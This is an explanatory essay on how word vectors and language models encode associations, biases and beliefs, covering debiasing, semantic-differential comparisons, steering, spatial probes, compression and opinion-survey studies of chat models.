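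Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the pattern remained after debiasing. They used a program to sort the debiased vectors of 1,000 words into two groups by similarity alone. Half were the words that had leaned most towards women, and half were those that had leaned most towards men. The groups matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy.

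This happens because debiasing changes a word's distance from "he" and "she" but barely changes its distance from other words. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which used to lean the same way. For professions, the correlation between a word's original lean and the number of its neighbours that had leaned towards men was 0.75 before debiasing and still 0.61 afterwards.

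Some of what remains reflects subject matter rather than prejudice. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp". A program could recover many of the original genders just by separating words about clothes and babies from words about sport, and good vectors should still connect "rookie" with "training camp". The 92.5% figure therefore overstates how much prejudice survived. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already acknowledged that it is hard to tell which similarities are due to gender. They estimated that gender accounted for about two thirds of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", but hardly any of that between "pitcher" and "softball".

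The surviving pattern can still do harm. Suppose a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions, which favoured men, and uses debiased vectors to represent the words in each application. The program can learn to mark down applicants who mention softball, and then those who mention words with similar vectors, without using names or pronouns.

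## Semantic structure inside large language models compared with human ratings

The results on gender and professions came from older, fixed word vectors. Two recent studies instead compared large language models' fixed token vectors and context-dependent vectors with people's ratings of words on qualities such as softness, kindness and beauty.

### The semantic differential

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as warm to cold, soft to hard and beautiful to ugly. This method, the semantic differential, measures what people associate with a word, even when the association makes little literal sense. For example, people can place "winter" on a scale from kind to cruel.

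The scales overlap heavily; for example, people tend to call soft things kind and strong things big. Osgood and later researchers found that three dimensions account for most of the differences between hundreds of words on dozens of scales: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The same three dimensions appeared in many different countries.

Researchers usually look for such dimensions with principal component analysis. Imagine a chart with one point for each word, where the horizontal position is its softness rating and the vertical position is its kindness rating. If soft things tend to be kind, the points form a long, sloping cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. The second is at right angles to it and covers whatever spread is left. When both scales have the same spread and a correlation of r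 (zero or above),

share of the variance on the first component = (1 + r) / 2

If two ratings have a correlation of 0.6, one number per word preserves 80% of the variation in both, compared with only 50% if they are uncorrelated, in which case nothing is gained by combining the scales. If 28 scales were unrelated, each component would hold 1/28 of the variance, or 3.6%, and three components would hold about 11%. Researchers name the components themselves, by looking at which scales and words lie at the ends of each one.

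### Fixed token vectors

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compares human ratings of words with the fixed token vectors of Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. The ratings come from a modern version of Osgood's survey with 1,750 respondents, roughly representative of the US population. Each respondent rated only some of the words, and an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. The comparison covers 301 words and 28 scales. It excludes words that the models split into several tokens, and scales that were too similar or hard to measure.

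For each scale, the researchers built a semantic axis by averaging the vector differences between ten pairs of opposite words, much as others had earlier built a gender direction. The pairs for the evaluation scale might include good and bad, and great and awful. A word's position on the scale is the cosine between its vector and the axis.

These positions correlated with the human ratings on every scale, at between 0.3 and 0.7, so they account for 9% to 49% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation). This is a substantial match, given that training never used the survey and that an average of 24 people's answers is imprecise.

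The axes also overlap in the way that people's ratings do. Across pairs of scales, the cosine between the two axes in the 12-billion-weight model correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between the same scales in the survey. Many of the cosines were between 0.1 and 0.3, whereas two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The model therefore had enough dimensions to represent softness and kindness almost independently.

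Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether this overlap was just noise by removing it with whitening, a transformation that rescales the space so that its directions no longer share variance across the vocabulary. Other researchers had used whitening to change one feature of a model without disturbing others. Whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%; for example, a correlation of 0.50 would fall to 0.40. The overlap therefore contains information about human associations.

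Three principal components accounted for 40–55% of the variance in the words' positions on the 28 axes in the models, and even more in the survey. The first component ran from bad to good in both. In the survey, the second separated "lazy" and "soft" from "sword" and "army", which looks like potency. In the Gemma models, it separated "plain" and "slow" from "spicy" and "fiery", and Kozlowski and colleagues called it "vibrancy". The third component was roughly activity in both. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

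### The middle layers

A model could store human associations in its first layer but use them quite differently in later layers. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, therefore examined vectors from the middle of two Llama models, one with 3 billion weights and one with 70 billion. They used the same survey, so the two studies test the models independently, but their human ratings are not independent.

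Words no longer had to be single tokens, so the researchers could use all 360 words, on 32 scales. They put each word into four short prompts, such as one asking for a definition and one asking for associations, and averaged the model's internal vectors. All four prompts performed similarly, which suggests that the result did not come just from asking for associations.

The correlations with human ratings ranged from above 0.3 to above 0.8 and were slightly higher in the smaller model. Three components explained more than 70% of the variance in the words' positions, but this figure depends partly on the choice of words. If most of the words were either pleasant and soft or unpleasant and hard, the pleasantness and softness scales would look closely related even if their axes were at right angles.

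Analysing the axes themselves avoids this problem. If the 32 axes were unrelated, each component would account for 3.1% of their variance, so three would account for about 9%. The first three components accounted for over 45% in the 3-billion-parameter model and over 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

The first component again matched evaluation closely, but the second and third matched the survey less well. Kozlowski and Boutyline found much better agreement when they rotated the three components, searching for the mixtures that best matched the survey. This suggests that the model and the survey share a three-dimensional space but divide it up differently. However, rotation also makes the test easier to pass, because a search for the best match will find some agreement even in unrelated data. The match with human evaluation is therefore well supported, but the evidence that models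 reproduce Osgood's other two dimensions is weaker.

### Making a piano more beautiful

None of this shows that the model uses the axes. To find out, researchers have to change the vectors while the model runs and see what happens, as in the Othello experiment. They call this steering.

Kozlowski and Boutyline asked a model whether it associated "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", and started its answer with "I find piano to be more". They compared the probabilities of the two adjectives as the next token. Then they repeated the question after changing the vector for "piano":

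new vector = old vector + 0.33 × (length of old vector) × (beautiful direction)

The "beautiful" direction has length 1. Suppose the vector for "piano" has length 10, so that steering moves it 3.3 units towards "beautiful". If the cosine between the "beautiful" and "soft" directions is 0.3, the same change also moves it about 1 unit (3.3 × 0.3) towards "soft".

Moving "piano" along the soft–hard axis will change the model's answer only if its later layers use the word's location on that axis. The researchers changed the vectors only where "piano" appeared, not at the position from which the model predicts the adjective, so steering could not simply have pushed the model into outputting a particular word.

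They did this for every word and scale, steering in both directions along each of the other 31 axes, for a total of more than 700,000 steered answers. The more closely two axes aligned, the more steering along one changed the ratings on the other. The 2025 study had found the same for the fixed token vectors. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call it kind. For the most closely aligned axes in the smallest Gemma model, such spillovers averaged about 10 percentage points.

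Spillovers were much smaller in the 70-billion-weight Llama model, but steering along an axis also had roughly ten times less effect on the rating for that same axis. Kozlowski and Boutyline concluded that the large model mostly resists steering. This explains the results better than the idea that larger models keep different qualities further apart, since that separation wouldn't make it harder to change softness by steering softness. The large model has many layers after the one they changed, and these may partly undo the change. Even so, the causal evidence is weaker for large models, and today's leading models are much more capable than either model tested.

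### Cruel winters

Steering shows that a model's associations affect its output, but not that the model believes them. Most people who rate winter as cruel don't believe that winter wants to hurt anybody, or act as if it did. The survey measures people's associations, so even a perfect match would show only that the model has matched those associations, and any claim about beliefs needs more evidence.

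A belief guides inference and action, but both studies measured only the choice between two opposite adjectives. If steering "winter" towards "kind" also led a model to advise a hiker to leave their coat at home, that would be better evidence of something like a belief.

The human ratings are also averages. If 12 people put a word at one end of a scale and 12 put it at the other, the average lies in the middle, where nobody put it. The respondents were American, but evaluation is the main dimension of such ratings in many countries, so ratings from elsewhere might match the vectors just as well. The match therefore doesn't show that the models learned specifically American associations.

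Some ratings correspond to facts. A person who rates a stone as hard both associates it with hardness and knows that it is hard. A high correlation on the soft–hard scale could therefore come from associations, from facts about objects, or from both. Places and dates are better for studying factual knowledge, because anyone can check the answers without asking people how they feel.

### Maps and dates

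In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed each of the Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal vectors. They did the same with other datasets, including the death years of 37,539 historical figures. They tested the probes on names not used to train them and scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

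The largest model reached 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, which suggests the information lies along simple directions.

However, a probe could score well even if the model had no map. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the model might only store which country each place is in. The probe could then learn each country's location from the real coordinates it trains on, and put every French town in the middle of France. They tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. The probe usually put the missing country's places in the right direction relative to other places, but at the wrong coordinates. They called this weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

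Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of the same information older word vectors contain, with no network processing the name. One version averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in a name. Another used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, so that people or places with the same name don't get mixed up. All three rows below come from the same test items:

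| Vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error for places | R² for year of death | Typical error for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over a name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Word associations therefore contain a good deal of geography and history. Barenholtz found that the vectors for eastern places tend to be closer to British spellings such as "organising", while those for western places tend to be closer to words tied to American universities and cities, such as "Purdue" and "Anaheim". A probe can combine many such clues to estimate longitude, even though none of these words specifies it.

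Llama 2 does better, and its typical error for places is less than a third of Wikipedia2Vec's. But Barenholtz showed that most of its advantage over averaged word vectors comes from getting the country or century right. Simply predicting the average position of each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96, higher than Llama 2's. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and actual latitudes was only 0.35 for Llama 2, compared with 0.06 for GloVe.

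When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, the predictions from every set of vectors were worse than always guessing the average position. For the Americas, half of the longitudes predicted from Llama 2 were off by more than 150 degrees. But a model could have a good map in its own coordinates and still fail this test, because a probe trained without any American places can't learn how those coordinates translate into longitudes on that side of the world.

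Gurnee and Tegmark also have causal evidence, which word-vector baselines can't provide. They found a single neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences of the form "this book by this author was written in 19" and set the neuron to different values. In every example they tried, this could change the next digit the model predicted. The model evidently uses some of its information about dates, just as it uses the overlap between beautiful and soft.

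A language model can store a true fact as an association, because "association" describes how two things are linked, not whether the link is true. Barenholtz accepts that language models may have internal models of the world and argues only that successful probes don't establish that they do. Similarly, averaged word vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of short stories that didn't name it, compared with about 8% for random guessing, but this doesn't show that the vectors understand emotions.

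### The convergence hypothesis

If models learn about the world itself, and not just about how people write, models trained on text and models trained on pictures should develop similar structures. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that they do. They argue that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more general.

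Their mathematical argument starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = ln(P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

For example, if snow appears in 1% of scenes, pine trees in 2% and both together in 0.1%, the PMI is ln(0.001 / 0.0002), or about 1.6. If each event produced its own distinct picture and piece of text, snow and pine trees would occur together equally often in both. Huh and colleagues show that some training methods make the similarity between two vectors match the PMI of the things they represent, up to a constant. Under this assumption, such methods would learn the same structure from pictures as from text.

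Real text is an incomplete record of events, partly because of reporting bias, and Huh and colleagues note that it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture. Experiments are still needed to test whether convergence happens, because the argument only explains how it could.

In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in a vision model and checked how many of those neighbours' captions were also nearest to the picture's own caption in a language model. The overlap was larger for better language models, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is above chance, since two unrelated models would score about 0.01 with, for instance, ten neighbours among 1,000 items. Most neighbours still differed, and the researchers left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference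 between the models. They also found that more detailed captions increased the overlap, and that colours which occur together in pictures form roughly the same layout as colour words in text.

The rising trend may be partly an artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity measures give higher scores to longer vectors even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, which favours deep models. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 pairs of layers, while comparing two 48-layer models gives 2,304, and the best of 2,304 chance matches is likely to be better than the best of 144.

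To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall layout disappeared. Models still matched one another more than expected by chance on which items are near neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also distinguishes the identity of neighbours from their distances, but it looks for shared structure on a larger scale too, using the shortest set of links that joins all the items. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local result. They also showed that Gröger and colleagues'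 correction can remove a trend because of how it handles the best-matching layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that whether the overall layout converges remains an open question.

Even if models converged completely, that wouldn't prove that the structure they share is the structure of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that pictures and text share structure but objects that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that a similarity may reflect a spurious correlation, and suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task.

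People choose what to photograph, just as they choose what to write. If both photographers and writers mostly portray nurses as women, vision and language models will agree about nurses, regardless of how many nurses are women. Huh and colleagues predict that larger models will reflect the biases in their data more accurately, without exaggerating them. So models could agree because they have learned about the world or because they have learned a picture of it that people share.

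### Tests in which facts and associations differ

A better test uses cases where the facts and the usual associations give different answers. For example, Toronto is almost two degrees south of Portland, Oregon, but people may assume it is further north because Canada is north of the United States.

*GPSBench* (2026) used 22 questions that other researchers had designed to expose such shortcuts. Accuracy was 70% on questions that can lead people to judge cities' positions by their countries, and 50% on questions that can lead them to assume two cities are aligned. Adding the cities' coordinates to the prompt raised both figures to 100%, so the model could work out directions but often didn't retrieve accurate enough positions by itself. This fits Barenholtz's finding that models are much more accurate about a city's country than about its location within that country. However, 22 questions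 are too few for precise percentages.

Widely believed falsehoods offer another test. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that internal directions separating true from false statements are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall a fact, and become unreliable when judging the statement requires it to compute and store intermediate results. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) looked inside models for students' misconceptions about mathematics. A model that represents a misconception separately from the right answer has learned what some people believe, but need not treat it as true. Nobody has yet tested whether changing these representations changes the model's output.

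Researchers could also use steering to study cases where people's associations differ from the facts. People associate sharks with danger, but mosquitoes kill far more people. Researchers could move "mosquito" towards "safe" inside a model, then ask it to rate how dangerous mosquitoes are and to estimate how many people they kill each year. If only the rating changed, the axis would carry an association separate from the model's factual answers. If the estimate also fell, and the model stopped recommending mosquito nets, it would be much more reasonable to call the state a belief.

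## What it means for a model to compress the beliefs in its training data

People often explain why a model's associations resemble human ones by saying that the model has compressed its training data, including the beliefs in it. Strictly, compression means using a model to store a text in fewer bits. More loosely, it means that the weights themselves are a shortened version of the training text.

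### Prediction as compression

If a model gives a text the probability p, a program can store that text in about

−log₂ p bits

where a bit is a single 0 or 1. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook model gave "all" a probability of .44, so storing "all" takes about 1.2 bits. Storing "that", with a probability of .08, takes about 3.6. These are the training errors from earlier (0.82 and 2.53) divided by ln 2, so pretraining adjusts the weights to make the training text as short as possible to store.

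The usual method is arithmetic coding. Suppose a model gives the three words of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the whole message has probability p = 1/32. The program starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first words in proportion to their probabilities. The actual first word gets 0 to 0.5. The program then divides that range among the possible second words, and the actual one gets 0.25 to 0.375. The third word narrows the range to 0.28125 to 0.3125. Every number in this range starts with 0.01001 in binary, so the five digits 01001 are enough to store the message. Anyone with the same model can divide the range the same way and recover the words. For long texts, Greene (2026) notes in *Compression and Intelligence*, the stored file comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum.

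Now suppose that after "The nurse said that", the next word in some collection of texts is "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. A model that gives each pronoun a probability of one half needs 1 bit to store it. A model that has learned the association needs, on average,

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The association saves half the space, whether it comes from who works as a nurse, who people picture as a nurse, or what writers choose to mention.

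Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used several language models to compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, reduced it to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so it probably contained many of the same articles. But in the paper's main results, Chinchilla also compressed photographs to 48% of their size and recorded speech to 21%, although it was trained on text. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, compressed them to about 59% and 30%, respectively.

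A small transformer trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the photographs when used to compress them. Chinchilla must have learned a more general way to find patterns in the beginning of an unfamiliar file and use them to predict the rest. Its compression did improve as it got further into each sample.

These percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and nobody can decompress the file without them. Including them raises the figure for Wikipedia from 8.3% to about 14,000%, so the method saves space only on very large collections of data.

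The equivalence also works in reverse, because any compression program implies a probability for each possible continuation. Delétang and colleagues used gzip to generate text, images and sound, though its images were much noisier than Chinchilla's. Since gzip is a predictor too, the fact that a system compresses text is not evidence for or against its understanding the text. To judge that, we need to know which regularities the system uses.

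### The blurry JPEG

Delétang and colleagues could recover every character because the compressed file contains the information that the model failed to predict. The weights alone lack this information, so they compress the text only in a looser sense. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had this looser kind of compression in mind when he compared ChatGPT to a JPEG, an image format that saves space by discarding detail. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. A house's floor plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy showed 14.13 for all three because the machine had saved space by storing one label for several that looked alike.

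Because the copy was sharp rather than smudged, the workers had no visible sign that it was wrong. Chiang argues that a chatbot's false statements have a similar origin, because the model has lost most of the original text and fills the gaps with plausible, grammatical text.

A rough calculation shows that the weights of Llama 3.1 405B can't hold most of its training text word for word. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes. The 15 trillion training tokens, at around four characters each, would take up about 60,000 gigabytes. Even compressed to 8.3% of its original size, the rate Chinchilla achieved, the text would need about 5,000 gigabytes, six times the size of the weights.

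A language model may reproduce one passage of its training data exactly and lose the next entirely, whereas a JPEG loses detail fairly uniformly. Chiang wrote that nobody would find an exact quotation in a model's compressed version of its training text, but Bender and colleagues had already cited work in which researchers extracted people's personal information from a language model. Larger models were more vulnerable to this.

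### What the weights keep

Chiang also explains how compression could produce something better than a blurry copy. The best way to shrink a file with a million examples of arithmetic is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and a plain table of the answers would take about a megabyte. A program that adds takes far less than a kilobyte and also works on sums that were never in the file.

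Chiang doubted that language models had done this, because GPT-3 got only about 10% of sums with five-digit numbers right and its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the 1. That was good evidence about GPT-3, but it doesn't show that compression can't produce general methods. The proofs of 2026 would be very hard to explain if today's models had only a superficial approximation of mathematics.

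Other things in the text are also worth keeping if they help with prediction. Habits of wording help because someone who writes "colour" is more likely to write "lorry" than "truck". Facts help too. In Chiang's example, pages about physics take less space to store once a program contains the rule that force equals mass times acceleration. Attitudes also help, since a model predicting an astrology column needs to have learned that astrologers call Leos generous, whether or not Leos are.

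Facts help a model predict a wider range of text than attitudes do. Supporters and opponents of a new bridge will disagree about whether it is ugly but agree about which river it crosses. Knowing the river helps a model predict what both groups write, as well as maps and traffic reports, while "ugly" helps mainly with what opponents write. This is a reason to expect pretrained models to represent facts and attitudes differently, but a mistake that everybody shares can help with prediction as widely as a fact does.

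Whether the weights keep a belief depends heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. Suppose one community wrote 1% of that text, and the model's error on the community's writing is about average. Halving that error would lower the overall average by only about half a percent. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, makes the same point about statistical models in general. Training a model to perform well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations, and the model may give no sign when it is in a rare situation.

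### Several viewpoints in one model

A model that compresses the writing of people who disagree is unlikely to be left with their average belief, because that average would be bad at predicting what any one of them writes.

Suppose a collection of posts discusses a proposed wind farm, which half the writers support and half oppose. Each post has ten places where the choice between two words, such as "investment" and "subsidy", depends on the writer's side. A model that averages the two sides gives each word a probability of one half every time, so it needs 10 bits to store the ten choices in a post. A model that represents both sides needs 1 bit for the first choice. If writers are perfectly consistent, it needs no bits for the other nine, because the first choice shows which side the writer is on.

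The models differ in the same way when they generate text. The average model would write a post that stays on one side only once in 512 attempts, and its other posts would contradict themselves. Real writers are less consistent, so the saving is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

A good predictor therefore has to keep track of who seems to be writing. The name of the website, a spelling, or an opening like "As someone who will live under these turbines" changes what is likely to come next. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*, a 2025 commentary by Shalizi, describes a prompted model's output as a sample of the text that would probably follow the prompt. Bender and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3 wrote in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, which suggests that it had absorbed more than one outlook. Chat models rely on the same ability to play characters.

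"The beliefs in the training data" therefore can't be a single set that the model has adopted. The model may represent what supporters and opponents of the wind farm each say without representing either side's claims as true.

Proportions still matter when the prompt offers few clues. If opponents wrote 80% of the posts and the prompt has no introduction, the model's post will probably start out hostile. Clues can also mislead. People making fun of vegans wrote some of the text that begins "As a vegan", so a model asked for a vegan's opinion may mix what vegans think with what others imagine they think.

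### The worldview claim in the stochastic-parrot paper

Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 about language models "absorbing the hegemonic worldview from their training data", meaning the outlook of society's dominant groups. They gave several reasons why that outlook would be over-represented. The training text for GPT-2 came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. The makers of another large dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly to do with sex. This filter must also have removed pages by and for gay and transgender people.

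These figures are good evidence that the text doesn't represent everyone equally, but weaker evidence about the opinions it contains. Reddit users chose the pages for GPT-2 but mostly didn't write them, and the age and sex of a website's users don't reveal what they think.

There is also a tension within the paper. Bender and colleagues hold that a language model combines forms "without any reference to meaning". The following statements can't all be true if their words keep the same sense throughout:

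- A language model works without any reference to meaning.
- A language model absorbs a worldview.
- A worldview consists of views about what people and things are like.
- Absorbing such views requires some reference to what they mean.

One possible answer is that the worldview exists only for people who read the output. A printing press that prints racist pamphlets has not absorbed their racism, which exists only for the people who write or read them. Bender and colleagues come close to this view when they summarise the danger as models learning patterns of forms "that humans associate with various biases".

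But this doesn't fit another harm they describe, in which word vectors or language models inside a classification system can bias its decisions, largely unseen by its users and the people it judges. If a program marks down job applications that mention softball, the bias has an effect even if nobody reads a sexist sentence. People give the program's scores their importance, but the link between softball and women was in the vectors before anyone interpreted a score.

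A better solution is that a model takes in a worldview through its associations. Bender and colleagues write that a model will pick up "problematic associations", and most of their examples are of this kind. Writers who say "woman doctor" but never "man doctor" treat doctors as men by default. Calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum" links women with childishness. The results on gender and professions show that a table of word vectors can reproduce such links without having any view about doctors. In this sense the fourth statement is false, because a model can take in a worldview's associations without its content.

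Critics can reply that a worldview is more than a list of associations, because it has consequences for new cases. If an invented country had passed a law last week letting foreign workers bring their families, a person hostile to immigration would have predictable things to say about schools, wages and elections there. To write that person's response, a model has to infer who counts as an outsider under the law and what the law changes. This requires more than pairs of words that often occur together. It requires a structure that relates concepts to one another, which Piantadosi and Hill would call a large part of meaning.

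Bender and colleagues could rely on the definition of meaning as a relation between form and communicative intent. A model might then contain a detailed account of how one group sees another and still lack meaning, because it has no intent. That removes the contradiction, but it makes "without any reference to meaning" a much weaker claim than most readers think it is. Associations explain word vectors and the simpler models of the time well. For today's models, which handle invented cases like this one easily, the critics have the stronger argument. They have shown that a model can represent a worldview, but not that it holds one.

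### Large models as cultural technologies

If a model represents many people's views, it may be a mistake to look for views of its own. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) takes up Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

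Farrell and colleagues also compare models to social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies, which summarise information that nobody could handle in full. For example, a buyer who sees the price of timber rise can use less of it without finding out what happened in the forests. Prices, government statistics and language models are all lossy summaries, and Farrell and colleagues borrow Chiang's JPEG comparison for the models.

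Summaries of this kind can favour some people over others. *AI as Social Technology* gives the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers at one grade, then mixed in just enough good grain to sell poor grain at a higher grade. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to challenge a system that looked purely technical. A language model's omissions may be equally hard to see. The view is most useful for drawing attention to who wrote the text, who rated the answers and who gains from the result.

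This view is less convincing about what models can't do. Farrell and colleagues describe them as fundamentally different from intelligent agents, with no conception of truth and falsity. Shalizi goes further and denies that models have goals even in the way a thermostat does. Neither claim follows from the source of the models' knowledge. People also get most of their knowledge from their culture, and they still have goals. Assistants that repair software by trying one approach after another already do more than a catalogue or a price does.

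Originality is a further difficulty. Alison Gopnik, one of the four authors, told the John Templeton Foundation that large models are "terrible" when they have to think of something new. The AI-written proofs of late 2026 are strong evidence against this, at least in mathematics. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle find things out for itself, but in 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from doing so.

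### Skills that come from nobody's text

Post-training is harder still to fit into the cultural view. Farrell and colleagues reasonably count human ratings as another form of human knowledge. But when a model trains on mathematics problems with checkable answers, it learns from its own successful attempts. People wrote the problems and the checking program but not the solutions, so a model that improves this way isn't summarising anyone.

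This also gives a reason to doubt the JPEG comparison. Chiang proposed that it would no longer apply once models produced text good enough to train new models. Models that learn from their own successful attempts meet much of that condition, but only on tasks where there is a way to identify the successes.

Models that compress text about equally well can differ in ability. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, the average prediction error, measures how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The Japanese news site oaoage (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article in *Anthropic の研究*. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 compressed text better than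 o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from "training a compressor". According to overfeed.news' summary of the post (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. The test data came from OpenAI's own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*), so these losses are weak evidence of how well the models predict people's opinions.

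Both companies' figures could be right, because better pretraining makes later training more effective. The figures don't measure how much of any particular proof depends on each stage.

A model can learn to prove theorems that no writer in its training data could prove, because a program can check whether a proof is valid. When a question can't be checked this way, such as whether a wind farm would spoil a view or whether nursing suits men, the model's answers depend much more on the beliefs of those who wrote the text, those who rated the answers, and the developers who decided what to reward.

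## Whose beliefs and stereotypes appear in chat models' answers

If a chat model has compressed the beliefs of the people who wrote its training text, its answers should resemble the answers those people would give. Nobody has surveyed those writers, so researchers compare models' answers with existing opinion polls of particular groups. They also give models tasks such as writing CVs and choosing between job applicants, where stereotypes could affect the result.

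### Giving a model an opinion survey

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave each answer letter as its next token, and compared these probabilities with the shares of people who had chosen each answer.

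The answers usually come in an order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all", so a near miss should cost less than a wide one. The researchers therefore calculated how far, on average, they would have to move the model's probabilities along the scale to match people's answers. With N possible answers,

alignment = 1 − (average number of steps moved) / (N − 1)

Suppose 40% of people answer A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. A model that always answers D scores 0.33, because 40% of its answers have to move three steps, 30% two steps and 20% one step, for an average of two. A model that always answers A, the most popular choice, scores only 0.67. A low score can therefore mean that a model gives unusual answers, or that it gives a common answer every time.

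Each of the study's 60 demographic groups matched the American population more closely than any of the nine models did. Most of the models were about as far from the population as Democrats were from Republicans on climate change.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries, using 2,556 questions from international surveys and one model from Anthropic. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but varied much less than people's answers did. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose a strong economy, while the model gave that answer a probability of about 1%.

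### Which groups newer models resemble

Newer models' answers still lean Western. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, and used its most frequent answer. The answers were closer to those of richer people, more educated people and people in more Western countries. A person's country predicted their similarity to the models about as well as 15 other characteristics combined, including education, income and religion.

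On the questions that every model answered, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average similarity of 0.75 and GPT-5.5 had 0.58. This doesn't show that Claude shares the values of more Europeans, because the measure depends on the distance between a person's answer and the model's, and a model that answers near the middle of every scale is never very far from anybody.

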